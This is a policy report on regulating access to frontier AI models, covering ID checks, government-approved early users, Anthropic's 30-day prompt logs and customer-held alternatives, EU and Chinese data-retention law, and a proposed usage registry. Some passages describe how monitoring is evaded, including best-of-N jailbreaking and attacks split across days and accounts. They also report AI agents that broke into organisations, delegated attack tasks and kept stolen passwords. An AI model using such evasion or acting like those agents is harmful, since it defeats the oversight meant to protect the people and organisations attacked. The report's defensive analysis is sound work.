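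Most people may not face a check. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company may ask for verification when someone tries to use certain capabilities, during routine account checks, or for other safety and legal reasons. The user needs a physical, government-issued photo ID and a phone or computer with a camera. The company may also ask for a selfie, and its privacy policy allows it to collect a template of the user's facial geometry, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*.

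According to Anthropic's *Identity verification*, an outside company, Persona, collects and holds the pictures. Anthropic does not store them itself but can look at them when it needs to, for example if a user appeals.

These checks should make false accounts harder to open, but Anthropic would often verify a customer's name without learning their nationality. A passport shows nationality, but an ordinary US driving licence usually does not, and foreigners living in the US can hold one.

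Recording only "identity verified" in the registry would therefore be too vague. An entry would be more useful if it listed which facts the provider had confirmed, such as name and age, and when. The government would not need a copy of the passport or selfie, and anyone who broke into the registry would not get one.

### Who chose the early users

The government remained involved in choosing users after the June orders. On 17 July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that the White House was deciding which companies could use the latest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen their own partners. One source said that the government would have to explicitly approve each list of selected partners for future releases. The process reportedly ran through Gold Eagle, a new government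 programme that works with private companies to find and repair software flaws.

A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that the government does not approve AI releases, that testing and meetings are voluntary, and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

The denial seems fair as a description of the June executive order, but it is hard to reconcile with what happened that month. Lutnick's annex named the organisations that could use Mythos, and a legal requirement kept out the rest. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to customers the administration had approved, and said such a process should not become the "long-term default", as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary route.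 Companies may not feel free to decline that route after seeing a competitor's best model switched off in an evening.

By early August the administration and the companies had agreed on a fuller framework, which the administration did not plan to publish. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that the list of trusted partners and the thresholds that determine which models are covered were also secret. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the framework applies only to closed models and calls for detailed logs of who accesses a model during the review.

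Those logs are the closest the US government has come to an access registry, but they cover a small number of people over a short period before release. The list of trusted partners identifies who has permission to use a model, but nothing suggests that it records how much they use it or for what. A prescription database, by contrast, records what a patient has received and leaves a doctor to decide on the next prescription.

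Some early access has to be selective. If a model can find flaws in banking software, it is reasonable to let the banks repair them before everyone else can use the model to look for them. But a place on the early-access list is also worth a lot of money. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, asks who sets the levels of access, by what published criteria, and what someone who is denied access can do about it. A small security company left off the list currently has no public answer to these questions, so it cannot argue that it meets the criteria.

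### Three designs for knowing a customer

Three other schemes try to establish who is using powerful AI. They apply to rented computing power, not to finished models such as Fable, but they are useful comparisons because each has to specify a customer, a quantity and someone to do the checking.

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim made the earliest of these proposals in their 2023 paper on compute providers, cited at the start of this report. They borrowed the know-your-customer check from banking. Companies that rent out computing power would verify large customers, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. The checks would start at a threshold of computing power associated with frontier models, which officials would adjust as the technology changed. The government could also have these companies suspend a customer's access, which would be impossible if the customer owned the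 chips.

The Commerce Department proposed a broader rule for cloud companies in January 2024, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*. It would have required them to verify the identity of every foreign customer, whatever the size of the account, and record details such as address, payment method and IP address. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

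Under this proposal, a cloud company would have had to establish which customers were American to find the foreign ones, so Americans would have had to provide evidence too. Anthropic would have recognised this problem in June. But the proposal allowed time for the checks and required foreign resellers to run them as well.

The department does not appear to have issued a final version. In January 2025, Trump revoked the executive order behind the reports on AI training. The identity checks rest on a separate order that he signed in January 2021, so the department could still return to them.

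The newest scheme, a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been renting such chips abroad without importing them. Whether the rule applies depends on the customer's ultimate parent (the company at the top of its chain of ownership), so a Chinese group cannot avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

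| | Egan and Heim, 2023 | Cloud proposal, 2024 | Chip rule, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Companies renting out computing power | Cloud companies and their foreign resellers | Companies that need a licence for the chips, presumably with the data centre's help |
| What they record | Verified identity and amount of computing power | Identity, contact, payment and network details | Ultimate parent company and amount of computing power |
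| What reaches the government | Reports on high-risk customers | Reports on foreign customers training certain models | Licence applications |
| Volume that triggers it | A threshold near frontier training | None for identity checks; a large AI model for reports | A threshold of computing power |

The chip rule avoids the worst difficulty of the June order because it requires checks on companies rather than individuals. A data centre has to trace who owns a customer, but not whether the customer's engineer is Chinese. A company can still hide its ownership behind intermediaries, and a rented account in someone else's name would defeat this check much as it defeats the others.

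A threshold also spares small customers. The June order had none, so it covered a single question from a foreign student just as it covered a month of heavy use by a foreign army. But a buyer can stay below a threshold by dividing its purchases among several suppliers, much as the companies accused by Anthropic spread their requests over many accounts.

A registry of AI access would do better to record each business customer's ultimate parent company than each user's nationality. A provider could establish the parent when a business opened a large account, before any emergency, and update the record if the business changed hands. This would help with a rule aimed at companies controlled from a particular country. But officials would learn nothing from it about the people using the account, and individuals who pay for their own subscriptions have no parent company to record.

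## The 30-day log required for Anthropic's strongest models

Anthropic also set its own condition for using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. From their release on 9 June 2026, it required every prompt and answer to be stored for 30 days, including for customers who had previously arranged for no storage and those who reached the models through another company's cloud. Many of these customers objected, and by November Anthropic was letting some hold the log themselves. The dispute is useful for thinking about a registry because it forced the companies to work out who should keep a record of AI use and who should be able to read it.

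### What providers normally keep

When somebody uses a chat account, the provider stores the conversations, at least so that the user can return to them. Anthropic ordinarily deletes prompts and answers within 30 days when a business's software sends it requests directly. Some businesses arrange for zero data retention, under which the provider does not store this content.

Zero data retention still allows companies to keep some data. OpenAI promises in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to keep no prompts or answers after processing a request, except for images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material. Anthropic may still store content to comply with the law or combat misuse, and it keeps the results from its safety classifiers. Some features are excluded because they cannot work without storage. Arkolith's *OpenAI Keeps Zero Data Retention for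 Frontier Models* lists stored conversations, files and batches of requests among the OpenAI features with different rules.

Zero data retention removes the content of a request but leaves the customer's name and the token count used for billing. These are two of the three fields in the hypothetical access registry.

### Why Anthropic wanted a log

Anthropic applies the 30-day rule to "covered models", whose abilities it considers a big step up from earlier models and dangerous if misused. It has added each new version of Fable and Mythos to this group, most recently version 5.2 on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

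Anthropic requires the log because some attacks don't show up in any single request. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. A filter that discards each version after checking it cannot count the attempts.

A patient attacker can spread harmless-looking questions over several days. Aleah Houze of OpenAI told reporters that someone might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*.

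Anthropic also wanted to catch people using a company's stolen login, and AI agents that go beyond their instructions. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords between sessions.

The argument is plausible, but Anthropic does not appear to have published how many attacks it found through the log that its checks on single requests had missed, so customers had to take the benefit on trust.

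By default, Anthropic's staff cannot open the conversations stored in the log. A small group of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled route, for example after an automated system flags something. They cannot alter the record of their own access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

Anthropic expected to lose business over the rule. In a risk report that Axios quoted in August, it called the rule "a decision we believe will be unpopular with customers" and saw a real commercial risk if competitors did not adopt a similar one.

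### What customers objected to

Some of the sharpest complaints came from users of Bedrock, the cloud platform run by Amazon Web Services (AWS). With earlier models, prompts had stayed inside AWS, and companies' lawyers and security staff had approved Bedrock on that basis. To use Fable in June, companies had to turn on a setting that sent their prompts and answers to Anthropic, with possible human review, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026).

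Even a customer that trusted Anthropic completely might have to amend its contracts, add Anthropic to its list of companies that handle personal data, and reconsider its legal grounds for each use. A healthcare company might have the agreement that US law requires for sharing patients' data with AWS, but not one with Anthropic. Some Europeans worried about the CLOUD Act, which lets US authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad. One German user called the rule a "deal breaker".

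The export order took both models offline three days later, but the rule was still in force when Fable returned in July.

According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS has since begun storing Fable traffic itself, and the old setting no longer sends anything to Anthropic. This addresses the complaint about a second company, but the traffic is still stored. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that AWS keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days and that its own staff may review what a classifier flags. For most of OpenAI's models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the flagged traffic. That is better for privacy, but an attack made up of requests that each look harmless may leave nothing in the log.

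### Checking a log without reading it

OpenAI previewed an alternative, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. The customer's prompts and answers stay on infrastructure the customer controls, or on OpenAI's with the customer holding the encryption keys. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests. When they find one, OpenAI receives the alert's category and severity but not the content, and decides whether to act against the account. The customer gets the full alert and can investigate it in its own records. To appeal, it can show OpenAI the relevant conversations.

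OpenAI's preview didn't explain how its software can analyse prompts that OpenAI's staff have no key to. Presumably the customer's system lets an automated process decrypt them for the check. If so, the customer has to trust that the process does nothing else. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, thinks the design is entirely feasible but hard to verify, according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). OpenAI planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September, but neither appears to have been announced since.

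The Stack reported that a day after OpenAI's preview, Anthropic employee Sholto Douglas wrote on X that his company had arrived at "the same solution". Anthropic announced it on 1 September as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). The company had consulted more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally important. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reported that eight members of a financial-sector security group had helped define who would hold the data and the keys, and when a person could look at the data.

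Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a customer can store its prompts and answers in its own cloud account, with its own keys and access rules. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons or the use of stolen logins. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, any flags go directly to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. Many of these customers work under rules about who may see legal advice, unpublished financial information or drug safety reports, and their staff are already cleared to see such material.

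Pogorelec reports that each flag arrives as a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or answers. Staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies cannot review the conversations. On Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company runs the checks, so the data never leaves its systems. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that some business customers could keep their own logs by 23 November. EFS is now in public beta.

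The two designs seem to differ in what the provider learns. OpenAI gets a category and a severity. Anthropic has said that flags go to the customer, but its announcement doesn't make clear whether Anthropic also gets a copy. The copy matters little if an intruder has stolen a bank's login, because the bank wants to stop the intruder too. But if the customer is the attacker, a flag sent only to the customer would warn only the attacker. Anthropic still runs its ordinary checks on each request, but it built the log because those checks were not enough.

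Limiting EFS to approved organisations reduces this danger, but customers who have less bargaining power, or whom Anthropic knows less well, still have to let someone else keep their prompts.

### What applies in December 2026

The rules for Claude now depend on the model and the customer:

| Customer | What happens to prompts and answers |
|---|---|
| Consumers | Anthropic stores them under its usual terms |
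| Businesses with zero data retention, using models that are not covered | Nobody stores them, as before |
| Businesses using Fable or Mythos on standard terms | Anthropic or the cloud company stores them, normally for 30 days |
| Eligible businesses waiting for EFS, using Fable | Nobody stores them for now |
| Businesses in the EFS beta | The customer can store them, and automated systems check them |

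The arrangement in the fourth row is temporary. It covers only a business's own internal applications, and Anthropic can withdraw it. On Bedrock it ends on 31 December, after which AWS will keep the traffic for up to 30 days. Customers who want to hold the log themselves will then need EFS.

These temporary terms somewhat weaken Anthropic's original argument that a 30-day log is essential for detecting sophisticated attacks, because the company has let some of its largest customers go without one for months. Anthropic probably considers a known bank a much smaller risk than an unknown account, which is sensible. If so, the case for storing everything is strongest for customers the provider can't vouch for, and a uniform rule was broader than necessary.

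### Four places to keep a log

The government, the provider or the customer could hold a log of prompts. The log could also be kept in an encrypted store that allows only preset queries, such as whether an account has repeatedly tried to get past a safeguard. OpenAI's option of storing data encrypted with the customer's keys is close to this. So is NPLEx, where a shop assistant needs to see only whether to refuse a sale of cold medicine.

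| Place | What it can detect | What a breach exposes | Who can be compelled to hand it over | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government copy | Patterns across providers, if something links the accounts | Prompts from every provider's customers | The agency, perhaps without the customer or provider knowing | Building and guarding a huge store; lost trust |
| Provider | Patterns across all of one provider's customers | Up to 30 days of prompts from many customers | The provider | Customers who leave or cannot join |
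| Customer | Patterns within one organisation | One organisation's prompts | The customer | Storage and staff to investigate flags |
| Encrypted store | Patterns that somebody has written a question for | Unreadable text and past alerts, unless the keys leak too | The keyholder for prompts; the operator for alerts | Complex engineering and outside checks |

Suppose an intruder steals a bank employee's login. On Monday the intruder asks one provider's model about weaknesses in payment software. On Wednesday the intruder uses a false account at a second provider to write the attack code, and on Thursday asks the first provider's model about avoiding security tools.

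A log at the first provider could link Monday's request to Thursday's. The bank's log could too, and the bank might also know that the employee was on holiday that week, but neither log would include Wednesday's request. A government copy would include all three requests, but an official would still need something to link the false account to the bank's. An encrypted store would flag the Monday and Thursday requests only if the questions put to it covered that combination, since nobody could browse the conversations on a hunch.

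The customer's log is the weakest against an actor with many accounts. Anthropic could compare the 24,000 false accounts with one another, but if each customer held its own log, someone would have to gather results from every log. The state sharing hubs do something similar for prescriptions, but EFS as described so far does not connect customers' logs.

A billion tokens of English text takes up roughly 4 gigabytes, which costs about ten cents a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but customers pay their cloud company to store, read and move the data. The larger cost is staff. A bank already employs people who investigate security alerts, but a ten-person company may have nobody to open a Safety Case. Gogia told CBINEWS that zero data retention moves the burden of investigating to the customer rather than removing it.

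Courts can order disclosure of any of these logs, but the customer's chance to object varies. OpenAI's users were not parties to the *New York Times* case, whereas a customer that holds its own log will usually learn of a demand and can contest it. If the customer's data is in a rented cloud, the authorities could ask the cloud company for it instead. That company should have only encrypted text to hand over if the customer keeps the keys elsewhere.

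### What current systems can do

Much of the technology for these designs already exists. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict models in use and found that fifteen rely on technology a major provider already runs commercially. The ratings are largely one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven and agreed on five.

A high rating means only that the technology is available, and a determined opponent might still defeat it. In Ansari's analysis, the methods are adequate only if the organisation deploying the model cooperates and the user has low or medium capability. None was adequate against a highly capable state that deploys the model itself. Ansari counts companies that build a model into their own products as deployers, so the need for cooperation also applies to customer-held logs. These logs suit a bank that wants to catch intruders,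 but a reseller working with the attackers could ignore the flags.

Ansari also notes that monitoring each query affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring the training of a model, and that the law on it is less developed than the technology. Encryption solves only part of the privacy problem. Even if the store can be used only to answer set questions, privacy depends on what those questions are, and whoever controls the list can add to it. A question about repeated attempts to make a nerve agent would affect few innocent people, but the same system could be used to identify every account that had asked about abortion pills. An outside body would need to approve each new question and publish the list, because customers could not otherwise tell what information about them was being disclosed.

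## How European and Chinese law treat compulsory usage records

US providers sell their models across much of the world, so an American registry of AI access would include many foreign customers, and foreign law may also apply to their records. The European Union (EU) and China have long experience of making companies keep records of phone and internet use. EU judges have limited the practice for more than a decade, while China makes companies identify their users and help the police.

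### The directive that the EU's highest court annulled

In 2006 the EU adopted the Data Retention Directive, which required phone and internet companies to keep metadata on all their customers' communications for six months to two years. The records showed who had contacted whom, when, for how long and from where, but not what they said. Police requested the records from the companies when investigating serious crimes.

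The Court of Justice of the European Union annulled the directive in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014). It accepted that the records could help to solve crimes, but objected that the directive covered practically everyone in Europe, including people with no connection to any crime. The directive also did not require a court or independent body to approve each request for the records, or require companies to store them inside the EU.

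The judges reasoned that metadata, taken together, can reveal a person's habits, movements and friendships. This weakens the argument that a registry of AI access would be harmless if it held only metadata. A monthly token total reveals much less than a list of phone calls, but a log of every session's time could show when someone works, sleeps or is ill.

Some countries kept their own retention laws. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), a case about Swedish and British rules, the Court held that national governments could not require general retention to fight crime either. They could still require targeted retention, for example of data about people linked to a serious crime.

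Limits on access matter too, because officials find new uses for existing records. According to EFF (2025), a digital rights group, British local authorities used data intended for fighting serious crime to pursue truancy, littering and dog fouling. In Ireland, a police officer used the country's data retention system to get an ex-partner's phone records.

### The exceptions

The Court has since allowed several kinds of general retention. Berthélémy and Lund (2026), in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission’s mass data retention*, summarise the two main rulings, both called *La Quadrature du Net*:

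| Record kept on everyone | What can justify it |
|---|---|
| Traffic and location data | A genuine threat to national security that is present or foreseeable |
| IP addresses, which identify internet connections | Serious crime, for a limited time (2020); any crime, if companies keep the addresses strictly separate from other data (2024) |
| Customers' names and other identity details | Any crime |

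The customer field of an access registry would therefore be the easiest to defend. Session times look more like traffic data, and retaining traffic data requires a much stronger justification. Even the national security exception has proved hard to limit, since retention on these grounds has in effect become permanent in France and Denmark.

These rulings are mostly about telecommunications, and an AI provider may not count as a telecommunications company. But the 2020 ruling also held that a government cannot make companies that host online content keep personal data on all their users. An AI provider could argue that similar reasoning applies to it.

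The closest case to a registry is *Privacy International*, decided on the same day in 2020. Britain had required phone and internet companies to send communications data in bulk to its intelligence agencies. The Court held that EU law forbids this even for national security. Like the British scheme, a government registry would transfer records from companies to the state, so it would face a harder test than the 2006 directive did.

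### Where European retention plans stand

The Court may soon relax its approach. On 3 September 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the judges, gave his opinion on a Belgian retention law. He thought several of its rules broke EU law, partly because they let companies extend the retention period and choose which data to keep. But he proposed allowing general retention of traffic and location data if companies keep the categories strictly apart, so that nobody can combine them into a picture of someone's private life. The opinion is not binding, and the judgment will come later, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026).

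Szpunar has a practical reason for wanting change, which is that the present rulings may require a company to keep several overlapping sets of data, one for each permitted purpose, and each additional set could be stolen. Berthélémy and Lund answer that the Court has always treated keeping data as an intrusion, whether or not anyone looks at it.

His proposal would not help an access registry much. The registry is useful because it puts a customer's name, volume and purpose in the same entry, and strict separation would prevent that.

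The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, wants to replace the annulled directive. It planned to finish a study of the likely effects by March 2026 and possibly propose a law by the end of June. *Towards new EU data retention rules* (González Vidal and Mildebrath, 2026) described the prospects as more uncertain because at least one influential member state had reservations. At that point, the Commission had not published its study. No proposal appears to have followed.

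Most governments still want common rules. All fifteen that answered a survey in 2025 wanted them to cover services that run over the internet, such as messaging apps. Privacy regulators warned against extending the duty to keep records to every present and future company that handles data. The plans do not seem to mention AI providers, but broad wording could cover them.

### Logs under the AI Act

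Article 12 of the EU's AI Act applies only to high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications or judge creditworthiness, and requires them to log events automatically. The logs must help people notice risks and check how the system is working. Under Articles 19 and 26, both the company that supplies the system and the organisation that uses it must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

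The Act specifies the minimum contents of logs only for certain systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who checked the result. The Act does not require other systems' logs to include a customer's name or token count.

National authorities can demand a company's logs if they give reasons, but companies do not send logs to a central database. The EU has postponed these rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

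Frontier models have separate rules, which the Commission's AI Office began enforcing in August 2026. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the Commission wanted to know how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside testers, and how they monitor use after release.

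Reports differ on who received these questions. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that more than 30 companies were asked about safety, security and training. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests to more than 30 companies concerned copyright, and that only some developers of the most advanced models were asked about safety. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, supports Euractiv's account, writing that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions.

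The EU AI Office sent information requests to companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. The requests came after the two companies' AI agents had broken into outside organisations.

The AI Office asks how a provider monitors its users but not who they are, much as an inspector might review a pharmacy's procedures without copying its prescriptions. The office can demand further information if necessary to judge whether a provider is complying with the Act. A sample of misuse cases might meet that test, but a monthly list of every customer would be much harder to justify. A provider that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its annual turnover.

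### Real names and police access in China

China also leaves most records with companies. Its Cybersecurity Law requires companies that run networks to keep logs for at least six months. Companies that offer phone lines, internet access, messaging or publishing must obtain users' real identities and refuse service to anyone who will not provide theirs. A mobile number often serves as proof, because the phone company has already checked the owner's identity.

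In 2023, China added the Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis, which cover AI services that generate text, images or sound. Providers must verify users by phone number, identity number or company registration code, check prompts and answers using software or staff, and keep logs.

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services require a provider that discovers illegal use to act against the user, keep the records and report it to the authorities. They also forbid providers from collecting unnecessary personal information or unlawfully keeping prompts that could identify someone. They apply to services offered to the public in China, so a company that builds a model only for its own staff is exempt.

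Under another rule, in force since September 2025, a provider may supply AI-generated material without a visible label to users who ask for it, but must keep a record of the recipients for at least six months.

None of these rules appears to require providers to regularly report each customer's volume and purpose of use to the government, so China does not have the registry described in this report. Its users are verified, however, and companies check what they write, which could make a separate purpose field unnecessary.

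Chinese officials can get the records fairly easily. The Data Security Law requires companies to cooperate when the police or state security services collect data for a criminal investigation or national security. The officials must follow "strict approval procedures", but the law does not require court approval. Police rules from 2018 also let officers enter a company's premises, check that it registers users and keeps logs, and copy relevant information.

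Europe and China both leave logs with companies but give users very different protection. Keeping records out of a government database does little for privacy if officials can copy them without an independent check.

China is stricter about sharing data with foreign governments. The Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law forbid companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement without approval from the Chinese authorities. A serious breach of the Data Security Law can bring a fine of up to 5 million yuan. If Moonshot kept its American customers' records in China, it would need approval to send them to American investigators, and probably also to a registry that those investigators could search. The US government could make reporting a condition of selling in the United States, but Moonshot would then have to disobey one government or the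 other.

### A Berlin firm, an Irish data centre and a request from Washington

Suppose a recruitment firm in Berlin uses an American model to sort job applications. The firm is a limited company and buys access through a US cloud company, which runs the model in Ireland. The US government wants to know the firm's name, how many tokens it used last month and what it used them for.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about people, so it offers limited protection for companies' usage records. A limited company's name is usually not personal data, and neither is its total use or a purpose such as "recruitment". The GDPR would cover the same three facts about a freelance translator who trades under her own name, because they are facts about a person. It would also cover a breakdown of a company's use by employee, and job applicants' CVs in the company's prompts.

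Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court or agency's order to hand over personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty under which countries help each other's criminal investigations. Without one, a company needs both a legal basis for disclosing the data and another permitted route for sending it abroad. The exceptions are narrow and poorly suited to a monthly report on every user.

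Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required cloud companies to protect non-personal data held in the EU against foreign government demands that conflict with European law, including trade secrets law. If a demand creates such a conflict and no treaty applies, a company may comply only if the foreign legal system requires demands to be specific, reasoned and open to court review. A usage record that states a purpose, such as "testing a new battery design", might reveal a trade secret, though a name and a token total seldom will.

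If the FBI suspected the firm of a crime, it could ask Ireland for the records under the US-Irish legal assistance treaty. Irish authorities would then obtain them under Irish law. This is the safest route for personal data, but it can take months.

The FBI could also try to get the records directly from the cloud company. In 2016, Microsoft won an appeal against a US warrant for emails stored in Dublin, but in 2018 Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires providers covered by US communications law to produce data they control wherever it is stored. The FBI can obtain a customer's name and payment details with a subpoena. It would probably need a judge's order for the token total and a warrant for the prompts. All of this depends on whether the law covers AI services, which courts have not settled.

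The cloud company could then face conflicting legal duties over personal data. An American court could punish it for refusing to hand the data over, while a European regulator could fine it up to 4% of its worldwide turnover for an unlawful transfer. The conflict is smaller if the company has already lawfully moved its billing records to the United States, where American authorities can demand them directly.

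A registry would be harder to reconcile with these rules because it would record the usage of people who aren't suspected of a crime. Legal assistance treaties and the CLOUD Act are designed for requests in particular investigations, so Congress would have to pass a new law requiring regular reports.

| Record | Investigation of the firm | Monthly registry |
|---|---|---|
| Limited company's name and token total | US order, usually without a conflict | New US law, usually without a conflict |
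| Company's purpose | The same, unless it reveals trade secrets | Broad categories only |
| Freelancer's entry, or use by a named employee | Treaty request; a direct US order may break the GDPR | New US law and probably an EU–US agreement |
| Prompts containing CVs | Treaty request; a direct US warrant may break the GDPR | Very unlikely to be lawful |

The EU and the United States have made such an agreement before. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed records of bank transfers from SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks and kept copies in the United States. Newspapers revealed this in 2006, and SWIFT later began storing messages between European banks in Europe. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement on access in February 2010 but accepted a second that July, under which the EU's police agency, Europol, checks each American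 request. An AI provider could also move its European records to Europe, but an American parent company that still controlled them might have to hand them over anyway.

Washington may not need the Irish records, because applications for American export licences already identify the foreign user and the intended use. If the government again required a licence for a frontier model, as it did in June 2026, the Berlin firm would have to supply its name and purpose or lose access to the model. European law would do little to prevent this as long as the answers concerned only the company.

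## What an AI access registry would record and what it would miss

No government appears to have published a design for a registry of AI access, so the one in this section is hypothetical. The closest published proposal is probably *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), under which cloud companies would log each customer's use of large-scale computing power against a verified identity. Regulators would inspect the logs and compare the names with international watchlists. But the proposal mainly concerns training models rather than using finished ones, and the cloud companies would keep most of the records.

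### Which models it would cover

The registry could be kept small in the same way that drug schedules limit prescription monitoring. Pharmacies in most states report opioids and sedatives but not antibiotics. A registry could likewise cover only models with the most dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make a biological weapon.

The same drug can also fall into different schedules. Codeine alone is in Schedule II, but a cough medicine with a little codeine is in Schedule V. AI providers have begun to sell models in a similar way. Anthropic's Mythos and Fable are one model with different safeguards. OpenAI planned a broad release of its Astra model but said only trusted testers would get its strongest hacking abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Google sells "Cyber Permissive"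 versions of its Gemini 4 models, and Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing* lists the Argon and Carbon ones at the same price as the standard versions.

The registry could record every customer of a restricted version of a frontier model, meaning one with looser safeguards on hacking or biology. For the standard versions of the same models, it would record only customers that used more than 100 billion tokens in a month. It would not cover older and weaker models.

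Government testers would recommend which versions to list and publish their reasons. Each listing would expire after a year unless the testers renewed it, because a hacking ability stops being rare once a model that anyone can download has it, whereas oxycodone is as dangerous now as it was fifty years ago. An expiry date would also make it harder for the registry to grow as the drug databases did, because officials would have to justify listing each model again.

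### How much use there is

The limit of 100 billion tokens is necessary because nobody could usefully record every request. Google processes nearly 32 billion tokens a minute for customers whose software calls its models directly, and its Gemini app has over a billion monthly users, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. One new model, Gemini 4 Neon, passed 100 trillion tokens less than three weeks after its November launch, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens*.

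By comparison, the pharmacies that McDonald and Carlson studied dispensed 146.1 million opioid prescriptions in 2008. Counting other controlled drugs would raise that figure, while the fall in opioid prescribing since then would lower it. If an average exchange with a model uses 5,000 tokens, Google's direct traffic matches those pharmacies' whole year in 23 minutes:

32 billion ÷ 5,000 = 6.4 million exchanges a minute

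146.1 million ÷ 6.4 million = about 23 minutes

The size of a registry depends on what each entry covers:

| One entry for each | Entries a year |
|---|---|
| Opioid prescription in the 2008 study | 146 million |
| Exchange in Google's direct traffic | about 3.4 trillion |
| Gemini app user, each month | at least 12 billion |
| Google customer above 100 billion tokens, each month | about 4,200 |

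The last row assumes that 350 customers pass the limit every month. According to a blog post by the investor Tomasz Tunguz, Google said on its earnings call for the fourth quarter of 2025 that nearly 350 customers had each processed more than 100 billion tokens. The number is probably higher now, because Google's direct traffic has tripled since then.

At the list price of Gemini 4 Argon, 100 billion tokens cost between $400,000 and $2 million, depending on the mix of input and output, before any discount for text the model has already processed. So this rule would cover only large businesses. It would miss the false accounts that Anthropic reported in February, which each used about 1/30,000 as many tokens on average.

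### The record and the rules

Each entry would have eight fields:

| Field | What the provider would report |
|---|---|
| Customer | Legal name, registration number and ultimate parent company |
| Checks | Which of these facts the provider confirmed, and when |
| Model | Name and version |
| Volume | Tokens for the month, with separate counts for input, output, reasoning and reused text |
| Route | Direct, through a cloud platform or through a reseller |
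| Purpose | One of about ten broad categories |
| Approval | For restricted versions, who approved the access |
| Status | Open, refused, suspended or closed |

The registry would not hold prompts, answers, network addresses, session times or the names of a customer's employees.

Providers could already fill in most of these fields. Ansari found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all meter every request and link it to an account, and that a regulator who demanded token counts could expect compliance fairly soon. The separate counts matter because a single total can mislead. A coding agent may send the same long file back to the model at every step of a task, and a single total would count the whole file each time, even though Google charges 95% less for input it has stored from an earlier request.

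Providers would report volumes monthly. They would report an approval, refusal or suspension for a restricted version within 24 hours, which is Ohio's deadline for pharmacies, because another provider might be considering the same customer that day. The registry would delete each entry after two years unless a court ordered it to keep that entry. This is shorter than Missouri's three years for prescriptions, but a company's token count from 2026 would be of little use by 2029.

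A provider would have to search the registry before giving a customer access to a restricted version, and could search only for that customer. Police and intelligence agencies would need a court order naming the customer. The registry would log every search. Customers could see their own entries and the search log online, although a judge could delay this during an investigation.

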